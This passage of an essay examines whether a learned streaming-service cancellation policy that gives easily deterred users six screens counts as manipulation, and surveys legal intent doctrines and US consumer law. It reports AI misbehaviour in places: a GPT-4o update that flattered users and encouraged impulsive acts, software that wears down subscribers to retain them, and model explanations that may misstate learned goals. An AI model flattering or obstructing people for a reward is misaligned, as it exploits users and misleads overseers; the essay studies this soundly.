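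The same applies to exits. In the invented example, the long exit lost an A/B test when every viewer got it, but a policy that gave it only to phone viewers would have passed the same test easily. Testing on average earnings can screen out sludge that is given to everyone and still let through sludge that is targeted at particular users.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-known case of a bad release that had done well in user tests. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the release. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

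The case involves both training and selection. OpenAI reported that the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. It released the update because of the users' response and later called that the wrong decision. Its explanation concerns ratings and apparent approval, so it doesn't establish that OpenAI chose the version because it brought people back. It also doesn't show that the model singled out susceptible users, although OpenAI noted that the chatbot's memory of a user made the flattery worse in some cases. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, so the people deciding had no figures that counted against the flattery.

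## Whether friction can be manipulation when nobody planned it

Suppose managers at the streaming service approve a learned policy, and it gives the woman six screens because people with data like hers tend to give up. Has anyone manipulated her? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes a very similar case, in which an algorithm tries out versions of a platform's interface and keeps the ones that raise engagement. It lists several possible answers but doesn't choose between them.

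A sceptic could argue as follows:

1. Manipulation requires a manipulator who means to influence someone.
2. No person meant this friction.
3. Software doesn't mean anything.
4. So the exit obstructed the woman, but nobody manipulated her.

The sceptic needs one reading of "meant" that makes both premises true. On one reading, someone means to influence the woman if they want her to stay subscribed. Premise 1 is then plausible, but the company meets its condition, because employees chose the retention reward so that subscribers would stay. On another reading, someone must mean to influence her in a particular way, by wearing her down with extra screens. Premise 2 may then be true, but premise 1 becomes much harder to defend.

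The philosopher Marcia Baron, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accepts the weaker condition. She holds that a manipulator needs only to aim at getting someone to do what he wants and to be reckless about how he does it. He may not even be aware of that aim. Kate Manne, another philosopher, gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives she thinks are neglecting her. Joan seems to be trying to make them feel guilty, although she never consciously intends to. The example supports Baron's view but only partly matches the streaming service, because Joan's motive and her gifts come from one mind. At the company, one person may want retention, another may write the screens, and software decides who sees them.

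Premise 2 is also less secure than it looks. Greene and Shmueli (2020) point out in *Beyond Our Behavior* that the designers of a learning system define its actions, its rewards and the categories it uses to describe people, and set any limits on the policies it may learn. At the streaming service, people wrote the six screens and chose the retention reward. The only thing nobody intended was for this woman to get the long exit. We wouldn't call a fisherman's catch an accident just because he didn't intend to catch those particular fish.

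The sceptic can reply that a fisherman knows how a net works, while whoever wrote the long exit may have thought its offers would persuade people, without realizing that it would mostly tire them out. That would make premise 2 true in the stronger sense, so the argument depends on whether manipulation requires intending the means. Premise 3 matters less. Whether software can have intentions is disputed, but it doesn't need them if a company's aim and recklessness are enough for manipulation.

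### Manipulation as indifference

Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, defines manipulation by two conditions. The manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something through some method, and disregards whether that method reveals any reasons the person has for doing so. A manipulator would have chosen the same method even if it had revealed no reasons. This definition still requires an aim, so it weakens premise 1 without abandoning it.

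In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) later replaced the aim with a function, which an influence can have even if no person, group or machine intended it. One of his examples is a subscription that is hard to cancel, whose design has the function of locking users in. He also now calls the manipulator's attitude "indifference" instead of "carelessness", because "carelessness" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan with great care.

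The learned exit fits this account. The policy chooses six screens because people with similar data stay more often after seeing them, and it would choose six screens of nonsense if those kept as many people. But the account also covers a welcome discount, if the software offered it only because discounts raise retention. Klenk thinks a politician who gives voters sound arguments purely because they win votes is still manipulating them. By that standard, the WeightWatchers offers were manipulative too, even though they came with a shorter exit.

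Klenk accepts that a great many sales will count as manipulation and replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. His position is consistent, but it makes the label less useful. If both the discount and the six screens are manipulative, the objection to the screens has to rest on something other than their being manipulative.

Dropping intent altogether creates another problem, which Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* illustrates with a man called Daniel. Another person's influence gives him an overwhelming desire to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a former relationship. The influence bypasses his rational decision-making, yet the person hasn't manipulated him. Klenk's idea of function may explain why. The person presumably isn't behaving that way because of the effect on Daniel, whereas the six screens appear because of their effect on subscribers.

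In *Defining Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) describes manipulation as influence that doesn't respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. This wording doesn't mention intent, although the definitions of lying and deception he discusses do. His first case is a platform whose AI learns which videos each user will click on, in order to maximize engagement.

However, Sunstein doesn't clearly reject premise 1. He doubts that any single definition of manipulation covers every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describing the same book, explains sludge as deliberate efforts to make actions harder than necessary, although his earlier work allowed for inadvertent sludge. His definition leaves room for unplanned manipulation, but it doesn't settle whether "respect" is an attitude someone must lack or a feature of the influence itself.

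If manipulation is a feature of the influence, parts of the long cancellation process count as manipulation. A screen that shows the woman what she has watched this month gives her something to think about, but a fifth request to confirm only makes cancelling more tiring. She may give up without having changed her mind about whether the service is worth $15.

### Definitions that require intent

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define online manipulation as covert influence that targets and exploits people's weaknesses in making decisions. In a version that Carroll and colleagues quote, the influence must also be intentional. A learned policy can exploit such a weakness without anyone intending it, so this version gives some support to the view that unplanned friction isn't manipulation.

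Some definitions of dark patterns also require intent. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) defines a dark pattern as deceptive or manipulative, intentional, and embedded in the interface. It includes obstruction, which discourages an action by making it harder, and gives the example of subscriptions that are easy to start and hard to cancel. Under this definition, six screens are a dark pattern if a designer meant them to trap people, but may not be if a program selected them. *The Siren Song of LLMs*, by contrast, counts emergent strategies as well as intentional ones.

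Cuvin and colleagues rely less on intent to find dark patterns. To test whether AI agents that browse the web fall for them, they collected 100 examples from live websites. A language model flagged candidates and people checked them. Inspecting a page this way can show that leaving is hard, but it gives only indirect evidence of why. The researchers also measured how often each pattern worked, which doesn't depend on anyone's motive. In their generated tasks, obstruction worked on human participants 44 percent of the time.

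They say a definition should require intent because this separates dark patterns from accidental bad design. That is a good reason to exclude a cancel button that happens to disappear on old phones. The learned exit is different because the program keeps showing it for its effect on retention, and would eventually stop if everyone began finishing all six screens. A definition could therefore exclude accidents by covering only designs that persist because of their effect on users, whatever anyone intended.

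Albanie and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in their early warning about unintended manipulation. They defined manipulation as deliberately influencing someone's behaviour to benefit some objective, so the strategies they feared most would not qualify unless the software itself can deliberate.

Greene and Shmueli suggest looking at dark patterns from the user's side. A user can ask whether a choice she didn't consciously make reflects anything deep about her, whereas designers ask whether it is right to build something a certain way. The woman's payments in the spring are poor evidence that she wants the service, regardless of who or what selected the cancellation process she faced.

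### Can visible friction manipulate?

Even a deliberately long cancellation process might not be manipulation, because the subscriber can see every screen. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum hold that manipulation is always hidden, and that we notice persuasion and coercion as they happen.

Klenk offers several counterexamples to the claim that manipulation must be hidden. In one, a worker competing for a promotion openly encourages a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to start drinking again. In another, an expert in targeted advertising sees more and more adverts for baby products as she approaches 30. She knows exactly what they are and still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the victim notices, so whether it happened depends on how alert she was. These examples make it hard to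 insist on secrecy, but the influence in them changes what people want or feel, and an exit screen may change neither.

Some philosophers treat manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, with nagging as a standard example. The fourth "are you sure?" prompt is much like nagging. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joel Rudinow narrowed this idea in 1978, arguing that pressure is manipulative only if the manipulator directs it at a supposed weakness. Personalized sludge nearly fits this description, but Rudinow's condition requires someone to suppose the weakness, and the policy in the invented example had only learned that the long exit improves retention among viewers on phones.

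Robert Noggle's "Mistake Account" offers a different test. He thinks manipulation works by inducing a mistake, which may be a false belief or a choice against one's own better judgement. The subscriber discussed earlier would waste $30 by staying and would pay $6 to avoid the effort of each screen. If she knows from the start that there are six screens, she is right not to begin, because avoiding them all is worth $36 to her. The company has made leaving take more effort than it is worth to her, but she hasn't made a mistake.

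Suppose instead that she starts without knowing how many screens there are and stops at the fourth. The remaining three would take only $18 worth of effort, so she should finish. If she stops because she thinks there may be ten more, she stays subscribed partly because the exit process hid its length, and a label saying "step 4 of 6" might be enough to get her to finish. A third subscriber knows she should finish now but puts it off until Saturday. On Noggle's account, the same six screens can manipulate the second and third subscribers but not the first.

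Joseph Raz held that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves people's options unchanged and corrupts how they choose between them. The long exit does change an option, since it replaces a quick way out with a slow one. Other philosophers allow for manipulation through a person's situation. In Rudinow's example, a man fakes a suicide attempt to get into a psychiatric ward. The police officer believes him. The psychiatrist doesn't, but hospital rules force her to admit him at the officer's request. He seems to have manipulated both. If so, an exit could manipulate the first subscriber too, even if she makes no mistake.

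### Four criteria applied to exits

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues sort these disagreements into four criteria: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They don't settle on one definition, because including or excluding any of the four causes problems.

One way to find a system's incentives is to draw a causal diagram with arrows from its actions to its reward. The system has an incentive to influence anything on a path between them. One path to the retention reward is to change a subscriber's mind and another is to make her give up on cancelling, so the system has an incentive to do either. But an incentive isn't enough for manipulation, since a system may never learn to act on it. Nor is an incentive necessary, because an untrained program could behave manipulatively by chance.

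Carroll and colleagues use intent to separate such chance behaviour from a systematic pattern. They say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective, and they stress that attributing intent to the system doesn't excuse its designers. A bandit that compares two estimates before choosing an exit is a borderline case at best, and researchers have no agreed way to measure this kind of intent.

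Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. The woman doesn't know that software used data about her to choose her exit, or that another subscriber answered one question and left. Carroll and colleagues leave open which kinds of ignorance should count. For exits, it helps to ask which kinds affect whether someone leaves. Knowing that other people leave more easily wouldn't make six screens less tiring, though it might make her angry enough to finish. Personalization can therefore be completely hidden while the friction works mostly through steps she can see.

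Under one definition, an action harms someone if she would have been better off on balance without it, so showing harm requires a comparison. For a recommender system, it is hard to say what users' lives would have been like without its influence. A cancellation process has a natural baseline, the short exit, and random assignment can show how many more people stay when given the long one, though not which individuals stay because of it. Most of the roughly 90 people per 1,000 whom the learned policy keeps in the invented example have lost money, although a few may come to enjoy the service again. The persistent phone viewers who leave anyway lose a few minutes, so the process also harms people whom nobody would describe as manipulated.

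### Three hard cases

Three versions of the long exit show where these accounts differ. In the first, a manager gives it to everyone because it raises retention. In the second, a program gives it to one person in twenty at random to collect data. In the third, a program has learned to give it mainly to easily deterred users, and the company never looks at who gets it.

| Account of manipulation | Everyone | At random | Learned, never inspected |
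|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden and intentional influence (Susser and colleagues) | Intentional, but mostly visible | Hidden assignment, but no targeting | Hidden and selective, but not intentional |
| An aim plus recklessness (Baron) | Yes, if the manager ignored how it worked | Doubtful | Yes, if the company ignored how it might work |
| Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Playing on a supposed weakness (Rudinow) | Only if the manager counted on people giving up | No | It exploits a weakness that nobody supposed |

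The sceptic's argument doesn't apply to the first case, because the manager intended everyone to get the long exit. If that exit isn't manipulation, it must be because it is visible or because it works through effort. The case therefore helps to separate the two disputes. Someone who thinks the manager's exit is only an obstacle should think the same of the learned one, unless singling people out makes a difference.

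The random exit is the hardest to classify. With 1,000 cancellations a day, 50 people get it, and about nine of them stay but would have left if given the short exit. They experience the same thing as people who get the long exit under the learned policy. Carroll and colleagues think that behaviour which occurs only while a system is exploring seems accidental, and that a definition of manipulation that doesn't require intent would wrongly include it. They are right about the individual assignment, since the program didn't pick those nine people because they would give up. But the company runs the experiment to find out what keeps people, and someone made the long exit available to the program. It seems better to say that the company tested an obstacle on them than that it manipulated them. The program then uses their results to learn to obstruct similar people.

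In the third case, the company doesn't know what its policy does, but it knows enough to check, because people there chose both the options and the reward. One answer in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that software can be manipulative because its designer didn't take enough care to prevent it. This assigns responsibility sensibly, but it can classify identical policies differently. If one company never checked its policy and another checked carefully but missed the pattern, only the first company's software would be manipulative, even though subscribers to both went through the same thing. Care seems a better measure of how much to blame a company than of what happened to its users. A test based on why the exit persists treats both policies alike, and under that test there is a stronger case for calling the learned exit manipulation than the random one.

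### Coercion, exploitation and discrimination

"Manipulation" may not be the best word for this wrong. Carroll and colleagues suggest that an influence is coercion when people know about it and don't assent to it. But they also cite a definition on which coercion leaves someone only one acceptable choice. Six tedious screens don't do that, since 89 percent of persistent users in the invented example who see the long exit complete it. The closed gym with no staff to take cancellations is much closer to coercion.

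Exploitation, in the sense of taking unfair advantage of someone, fits the woman's case better. It requires no deceit, so it doesn't matter that she saw every screen, and the company profits from a tendency she already had. The sceptic could object that a company can't take advantage of something it doesn't know about, but this objection no longer applies once someone at the company finds out, because continuing to collect the money is then a decision.

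Sophie Gibert, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. If she is right, we could set aside the sceptic's premises and ask whether subscribers have a right to leave without needless effort. That right would need independent grounds, and a contract that lets people cancel at any time seems to provide some.

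A complaint of unfair discrimination captures the wrong that personalization adds. Persistent phone viewers get a harder exit than other persistent users, and watching on a phone can't justify unequal friction the way a risk of fraud can. But the company could answer this complaint by giving everyone six screens. In the invented example, that would end the unequal treatment but roughly double the number of people who stay only because of the extra steps, from about 90 to 183 in every 1,000.

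## Whose intent could count when a learned policy does the harm

A legal rule that depends on intent usually requires a particular state of mind, and a case can fail if nobody at the company had it. The Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have adapted, ranks purpose highest, followed by knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Courts sometimes treat wilful blindness as knowledge. In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton (2021) compares these terms in American and English law and notes that contract, tort and regulatory law often borrow them from criminal law.

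| State of mind | What it requires | Example at the streaming service |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A conscious aim to bring about the result | A manager adds screens so that tired subscribers will give up |
| Knowledge | Awareness that the result is practically certain | A manager would rather persuade people, but has proof that most of those who stay have simply given up |
| Wilful blindness | Believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation | A manager suspects this and tells an analyst to stop looking into it |
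| Recklessness | Consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk | An engineer warns that the software may learn to wear people down, and the manager launches it unchecked |
| Negligence | Missing a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | Nobody thinks about who will get the long exit |

Managers can have a different state of mind about each result. At the streaming service, their purpose is to keep subscribers. They may know, suspect or have no idea that people stay because they give up on leaving, and they may never have considered who gets the long exit process. Proof that they intended to keep subscribers does not prove that they knew about or intended these other results. Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, describes a similar gap in lawsuits over high-speed trading. One American court required a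 "conscious object of influencing prices" and held that knowing a trade might affect the market was not enough.

Knowledge also depends on whether the rule concerns one subscriber or many. In the invented example, an easily deterred user who gets the long exit has a 74 percent chance of giving up, well short of practical certainty. But the chance that ten such users all finish is about one in 650,000. A company could therefore be practically certain that its policy will stop some users without being certain that it will stop this woman.

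### Choosing the reward and the options

Bathaee argues that machines have no intent, and that their design shows at most which goals people sought and which means they permitted. The streaming service sought retention, and the means it permitted included six screens. An email asking for screens that would tire people out would establish intent. The first American criminal conviction for spoofing, which is placing orders while planning to cancel them, relied on similar evidence. The programmer testified that the trader had asked for software that would act like a decoy.

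Without such evidence, a court has to infer the designer's intent from the goal and the options. Ashton notes that criminal law treats a necessary step towards an intended result as intended. An English court held that a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption had still intended to corrupt an official. But subscribers don't have to give up in order to be retained, since they may also stay for the discount. Choosing the retention reward therefore doesn't amount to intending that people give up.

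The content of the options is better evidence. If the last three screens only ask the subscriber to confirm again, they can hardly persuade her to stay, and whoever wrote them will struggle to name a purpose other than making it harder to cancel. The designer might reply that she only made the long cancellation process available for the software to use if it kept subscribers, but that condition may not help her. In *Holloway v. United States*, a man accused of carjacking argued that he would have killed drivers only if they had refused to hand over their keys. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, although Ashton adds that similar arguments have succeeded in other cases.

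It is harder to show that the designer intended the targeting. In the invented example, with the same two exits available, the system can learn to give the long one to everyone, to phone viewers only or to nobody, depending on how much the company loses by annoying people. The pattern also depends on a proxy the designer may never have thought of. So before launch, she can't be practically certain that easily deterred users will get the harder exit more often. But she can be aware of a substantial risk that they will, and if she ignores it without good reason, she is reckless. Treating her as intending whatever maximizes the reward would mean that she also intended every trick training might find, including ones nobody could have predicted.

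A court must also decide at what point in time to assess intent. In *Quoine v B2C2*, Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that software had made at about 250 times the going rate. Because the programs were deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, the court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the code. It found no proof the programmer had known that only a mistaken party would accept such a price, and it refused to treat the trades as void. A bandit that keeps learning is different, because its designer may have finished work months before it first favoured the long exit for phone viewers. By then, the people running it are better placed to know what it does.

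### What the company learns after launch

The law usually derives a company's state of mind from its employees. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Corporate Crime Escape Hatch*, the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis warns that companies will become increasingly immune from liability as algorithms replace those employees. One partial remedy, discussed in *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, is the collective knowledge doctrine, which lets a court combine what several people know. At the streaming service, three employees might know the whole pattern only between them: an analyst knows that phone viewers get the long exit, a complaints manager that people stop partway, and a designer that the last screens persuade nobody.

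Suppose a dashboard shows that 40.5 percent of phone viewers stay after the long exit, compared with 10.4 percent after the short one. Managers then know that the long exit keeps more phone viewers, but they could still believe that those viewers stay because they like the offers. They learn about only one person from a complaint, and in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment the anger came from people who had held out, not from those who gave in. Auditors could ask a sample of people who stayed whether they had still wanted to leave.

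Once managers have that answer, they can be practically certain that the policy will obstruct more people tomorrow. In the invented example, for every 1,000 people who try to cancel, the policy keeps about 90 who would otherwise have left. At 1,000 attempts a day, leaving it in place for another month keeps about 2,700 more. Harm that was perhaps only negligent before the audit is now knowing, even though the software hasn't changed. Managers can't easily claim that they are merely failing to act, because the company continues to charge people's cards. Ashton suggests that running an algorithm with a fixed policy is arguably a commitment to future conduct, which here means showing six screens to the next person who tries to cancel on a phone.

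Managers may know that a policy makes people give up without having that as their purpose, since they may regret it and keep the policy for the money. In American tort law this distinction often makes little difference. Ayres and Balkin (2024) point out in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that someone who goes ahead knowing that a result is substantially certain is treated as having intended it. Where a rule requires purpose, proving it would take further evidence, such as a memo recommending the policy because people who give up are profitable.

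Rules based on knowledge give managers a reason not to order the audit. The doctrine of wilful blindness only partly removes that reason. Under the US Supreme Court's 2011 test, a person must already believe that the fact is highly probable and must act deliberately to avoid learning it. A manager who cancelled an audit after an analyst's warning would meet this test, but one who never thought of ordering an audit would not. Bathaee suggests that a trader who suspects his software of spoofing may be wilfully blind if he doesn't monitor it. That case is harder because failing to monitor is less clearly a deliberate act than cancelling an audit.

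Some scholars look for a company's state of mind in its records and procedures instead. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (Perrier, 2025) proposes ways to measure corporate knowledge and matches them to legal categories, including recklessness, wilful blindness and constructive knowledge (what a company should have known). *Catching the corporate conscience* (Bant, 2022) argues that a company's systems, policies and practices manifest its state of mind, an approach Australia's High Court recently approved. *Rethinking Public Responsibility* (Bant, 2025) applies this approach to Robodebt, the Australian government's automated welfare-debt scheme, and suggests that the organization had a culpable mindset that went well beyond the mistakes and ignorance ministers and officials admitted to.

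Under Bant's approach, the reward for retention, the set of long cancellation processes and the lack of any check on who gets them could all be evidence of what the streaming service intended. The approach fits less well if managers honestly tried to prevent the pattern but missed it.

### Does the bandit intend anything?

Computer scientists have tried to define intent in a way that doesn't require a human mind. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refine this into a test. An agent that chose action a intended outcome O if, for some alternative a′,

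E[U | a] ≤ E[U | a′, with O fixed as a would have made it]

Here E[U] is the reward the agent expects. The full definition also covers sets of outcomes and leaves out any that aren't needed to satisfy the inequality. Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would have left the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still have burned the garage if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

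For phone viewers in the invented example, the long exit earns an average of $7.40 and the short one $3.12. If the short exit were guaranteed to keep exactly the same people as the long one, it would earn $12.16, because the people who left would no longer be angry about six steps. That is more than $7.40, so the bandit meets the test for intending phone viewers to stay. Of the 122 who stay, about 31 are exceptions because they would have stayed after the short exit too. Ward and colleagues make the same exception for someone who falls asleep with a video app running, where the recommender is rewarded for something it didn't cause.

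Whether the bandit also intends people to give up depends on whose model of the world we use. An outsider can see that extra screens tire people until they give up and stay subscribed. Ward and colleagues count the necessary steps towards a goal as intended, so a robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans. But they also say that intent depends on the agent's own beliefs. In their example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis didn't intend to kill him that way. The bandit's model contains facts about the user, a choice of exit and a reward. Nothing in it represents giving up, so by its own model the bandit can't intend people to do that.

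Outsiders often can't examine a system's beliefs, so Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural test for intent. The tester guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes what it does. Other researchers had trained a program on a video game in which the coin was always at the far end of the level. When they put the coin right in front of the program, it carried on to the end, so it did not intend to get the coin.

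We could test for intent by making the short exit retain as many people as the long one. A bandit that was still learning would eventually switch to the short exit, but a policy that had stopped learning would go on showing six screens. By this test, only the learning version has intent, although the woman's experience is the same with either. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions of their definition are equivalent, but only for systems that make the best choice under every such change, which a frozen policy doesn't do.

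Neither version captures the targeting very well. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can't intend an outcome that would be the same whatever it did. The bandit's choice doesn't affect whether someone is easily deterred, so at most it intends her to stay or give up, not to be easily deterred.

Ashton's definition of direct intent is closer to legal practice. It requires that the agent had an alternative, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its action could cause it, and aimed at it. An agent counts as aiming at a result if it rejected an option it expected to be less likely to cause that result. The bandit meets all four conditions for people staying, but it meets the second for people giving up only if its data include something like the screen where each person stopped, and it would be odd for a company's guilt to depend on whether it recorded that.

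The bandit is best described as aiming to keep the woman subscribed and producing the obstruction as a means to that end. Ashton thinks an algorithm's intent may be useful evidence of what its owner meant or knew, even if it isn't the same as the owner's intent. If the bandit switches exits in the test, the result shows what its reward favours, and a company that has seen that result can no longer say it didn't know.

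Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blame without requiring intent. They start with how much more likely an action made the bad outcome than an alternative would have, and reduce the blame if the alternative was burdensome. For a phone viewer who gets the long exit, the increase is 40.5 minus 10.4, or about 30 percentage points. They would also use the probabilities that someone should have known, as with a doctor who never read the warnings about a drug. By that measure, a company could be to blame for a pattern it never looked for.

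### Why a language model's explanation is weak evidence

A language model that handles cancellations could write out its reasons, and these might look like direct evidence of intent. Suppose it writes that it is asking another question to find the subscriber a better plan. If training rewarded the model only when people stayed, that training did not check whether its explanations were true. The model could give the same explanation whether it was helping the subscriber or delaying her.

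Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana" and added that the user would say it only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that "monkey" was the first step, and it moved on once the user had said the word. Its behaviour matched its explanation, but the researchers had given it both the goal and the steps. The match is therefore weak evidence that a model would accurately report a goal it had learned in training.

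Evidence from behaviour can mislead too. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have alerted it to what the instructions were for, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Telling a retention chatbot that a subscriber will stay anyway could likewise change its behaviour for reasons unrelated to its intent.

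### Rules that avoid the search for intent

Bathaee argues that opaque software defeats intent tests in three ways. If people can't predict what the software will do, it is hard to show that they intended the effect. If they can't find out why it acted, a court can't examine the reasons. And if claimants must show intent before a case can proceed, some cases will never proceed. With the exits, intent is hard to prove mainly for another reason. The policy in the invented example is one readable line, but it doesn't show why phone viewers stay.

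Bathaee proposes a sliding scale. Ordinary intent tests would apply to transparent software under human supervision. As supervision and transparency decrease, the people who build or use the software would bear more of the risk. They would be liable for careless testing or monitoring and, in the most dangerous uses, for harm that no amount of care would have prevented. He draws on the law of employers and agents. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that a tavern keeper was responsible when a servant sold bad wine, because the keeper had implicitly given a general command to sell it. An instruction to retain subscribers is a similar general command.

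Ayres and Balkin would hold the people and companies that use AI to objective standards, which depend on what a reasonable person would do. Where the law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human being, they would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the program acted reasonably. They would also presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Their examples concern defamation and copyright, but their principle that nobody should be able to reduce their duty by replacing a person with software also fits cases where users try to leave a service. If a call-centre worker may not wear down hesitant callers, the company shouldn't be able to use a bandit algorithm to do it.

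Ayres and Balkin would also require designers of text-generating AI to keep updating their systems as new problems appear. Under a similar duty, the streaming service couldn't defend its policy by showing that the policy was harmless at launch.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, object that denying AI any intent underestimates how far the law has already moved away from requiring actual mental states. Companies can have criminal intent, and people can make binding contracts they privately meant as jokes. Gervais and Nay would let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes and attribute it to the people or companies behind it. Their proposal differs less in practice from Ayres and Balkin's than this criticism suggests, because Ayres and Balkin would also ascribe intentions to programs where necessary. Both approaches could make the streaming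 service liable, although a finding of intent may bring a heavier penalty than a finding of carelessness.

*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes another option, which is to design AI agents to avoid conduct that would be a legal wrong if a human did it. This works well for rules about conduct. But if the wrong requires intent, we would have to imagine a human who shows certain people six screens and decide what that human was thinking.

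Objective standards could also punish honest experiments. In 1960, the House of Lords adopted a rule like Ayres and Balkin's presumption, holding that people intend the natural and foreseeable consequences of their actions. Ashton reports that the law soon changed because the rule blurred the line between murder and manslaughter. Bathaee worries that liability without fault would discourage new companies from using AI, since they couldn't predict what they might have to pay for.

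Ayres and Balkin reply that the law requires proof of a guilty mind partly to protect human freedom, for example so that people aren't afraid to speak. A program has no such freedom and can't be frightened into silence. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the engineers who run the experiments can be frightened. Ayres and Balkin's preference for reasonable care is a better answer. For copyright, they propose a safe harbour for companies that have taken sufficient steps to reduce the risk.

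Bathaee's concern about unpredictable liability is also weaker for exits, because the company chooses the options and can measure their effects. Suppose the streaming service gives 50 people a day the long exit at random for a week. About 64 people who would otherwise have left will stay. If the company were liable regardless of fault, it would have to compensate them all, so it might never run the test that reveals the harm. Under a standard of reasonable care, it could run the test if it had a good reason to think the long exit might help people, limited the number exposed and acted on the results. It would have a much weaker defence if it found that people were giving up and let the bandit continue.

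## Intent and effect in United States consumer law

Much of American consumer law already uses objective standards. A subscription service can break the main federal statutes without meaning to, but fines and its managers' personal liability usually depend on what people knew. The streaming service's cancellation process could therefore be illegal from its first day, but the most expensive consequences might not start until someone at the company understands what the software is doing.

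### Unfairness and deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, restated the tests for both, neither of which mentions intent, in its *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026). A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. It is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision.

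The injury would be easy to show. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a small harm to many people can count as substantial. The learned policy in the invented example keeps about 2,700 people a month who would otherwise have left. If each of them wastes $10 on one extra month, they lose $27,000 in total.

The company would probably contest most strongly whether people could have avoided the injury. It would say that anyone can click through six screens and that most persistent users do. The FTC could reply that its 1980 statement covers a seller who "unreasonably creates or takes advantage of an obstacle" to consumers' free choice. It could add that phone viewers are about four times as likely to stay when they get the long exit. That figure is better evidence that the screens caused the injury than that people couldn't avoid it, and a judge might still think it reasonable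 to expect an adult to click six times.

The company could also argue that its software benefits customers because it spares 700 of every 1,000 people the long exit. That argument holds only if the alternative is a long exit for everyone. The company could instead give everyone the short exit it already has, and show its discounts beside the cancel button.

Deception fits less well, because six accurate screens may mislead nobody. A case would probably rest on a promise such as "cancel anytime", or on a button marked "end membership" that only opens another page. If the exit is personalized, the same promise can be accurate for one subscriber and misleading for another. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, when a practice mainly affects a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it, whether or not the company was targeting them.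 Phone viewers could be such a group.

Getting money back under Section 5 alone is harder. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the FTC could not obtain refunds through its usual route to federal court. For a practice that breaks only Section 5, the agency generally has to win an administrative order first and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent". If nobody planned the exit process, the FTC might get an order to stop the practice but no refunds for the people who had paid.

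### The duty to provide a simple way out

The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA) gives the FTC a more direct way to seek refunds for a violation, because the agency does not have to prove what anyone at the company knew. The act covers online sales in which the seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to keep paying, which includes most subscriptions. The seller must disclose the terms before taking billing details, get informed consent before charging, and provide "simple mechanisms for a consumer to stop recurring charges".

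Civil penalties require knowledge, but the FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone at the company actually knew it was breaking the rule. Under the statute, "knowledge fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances" is enough. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2025) in the FTC's case against Amazon, that means a reasonable person in the company's position would have known that the rule existed and that the conduct broke it. A company can defend itself by showing that it made an honest mistake about the law.

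This standard matters for the learned exit because a company violates ROSCA by charging people without giving them a simple way to stop. It would be enough for the FTC to prove that a reasonable company would have known that the long exit was in use and wasn't simple, even if the streaming service didn't know its software gave that exit to easily deterred users. Managers who never looked at the policy still knew that employees had written six screens for it to show.

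### FTC v. Amazon

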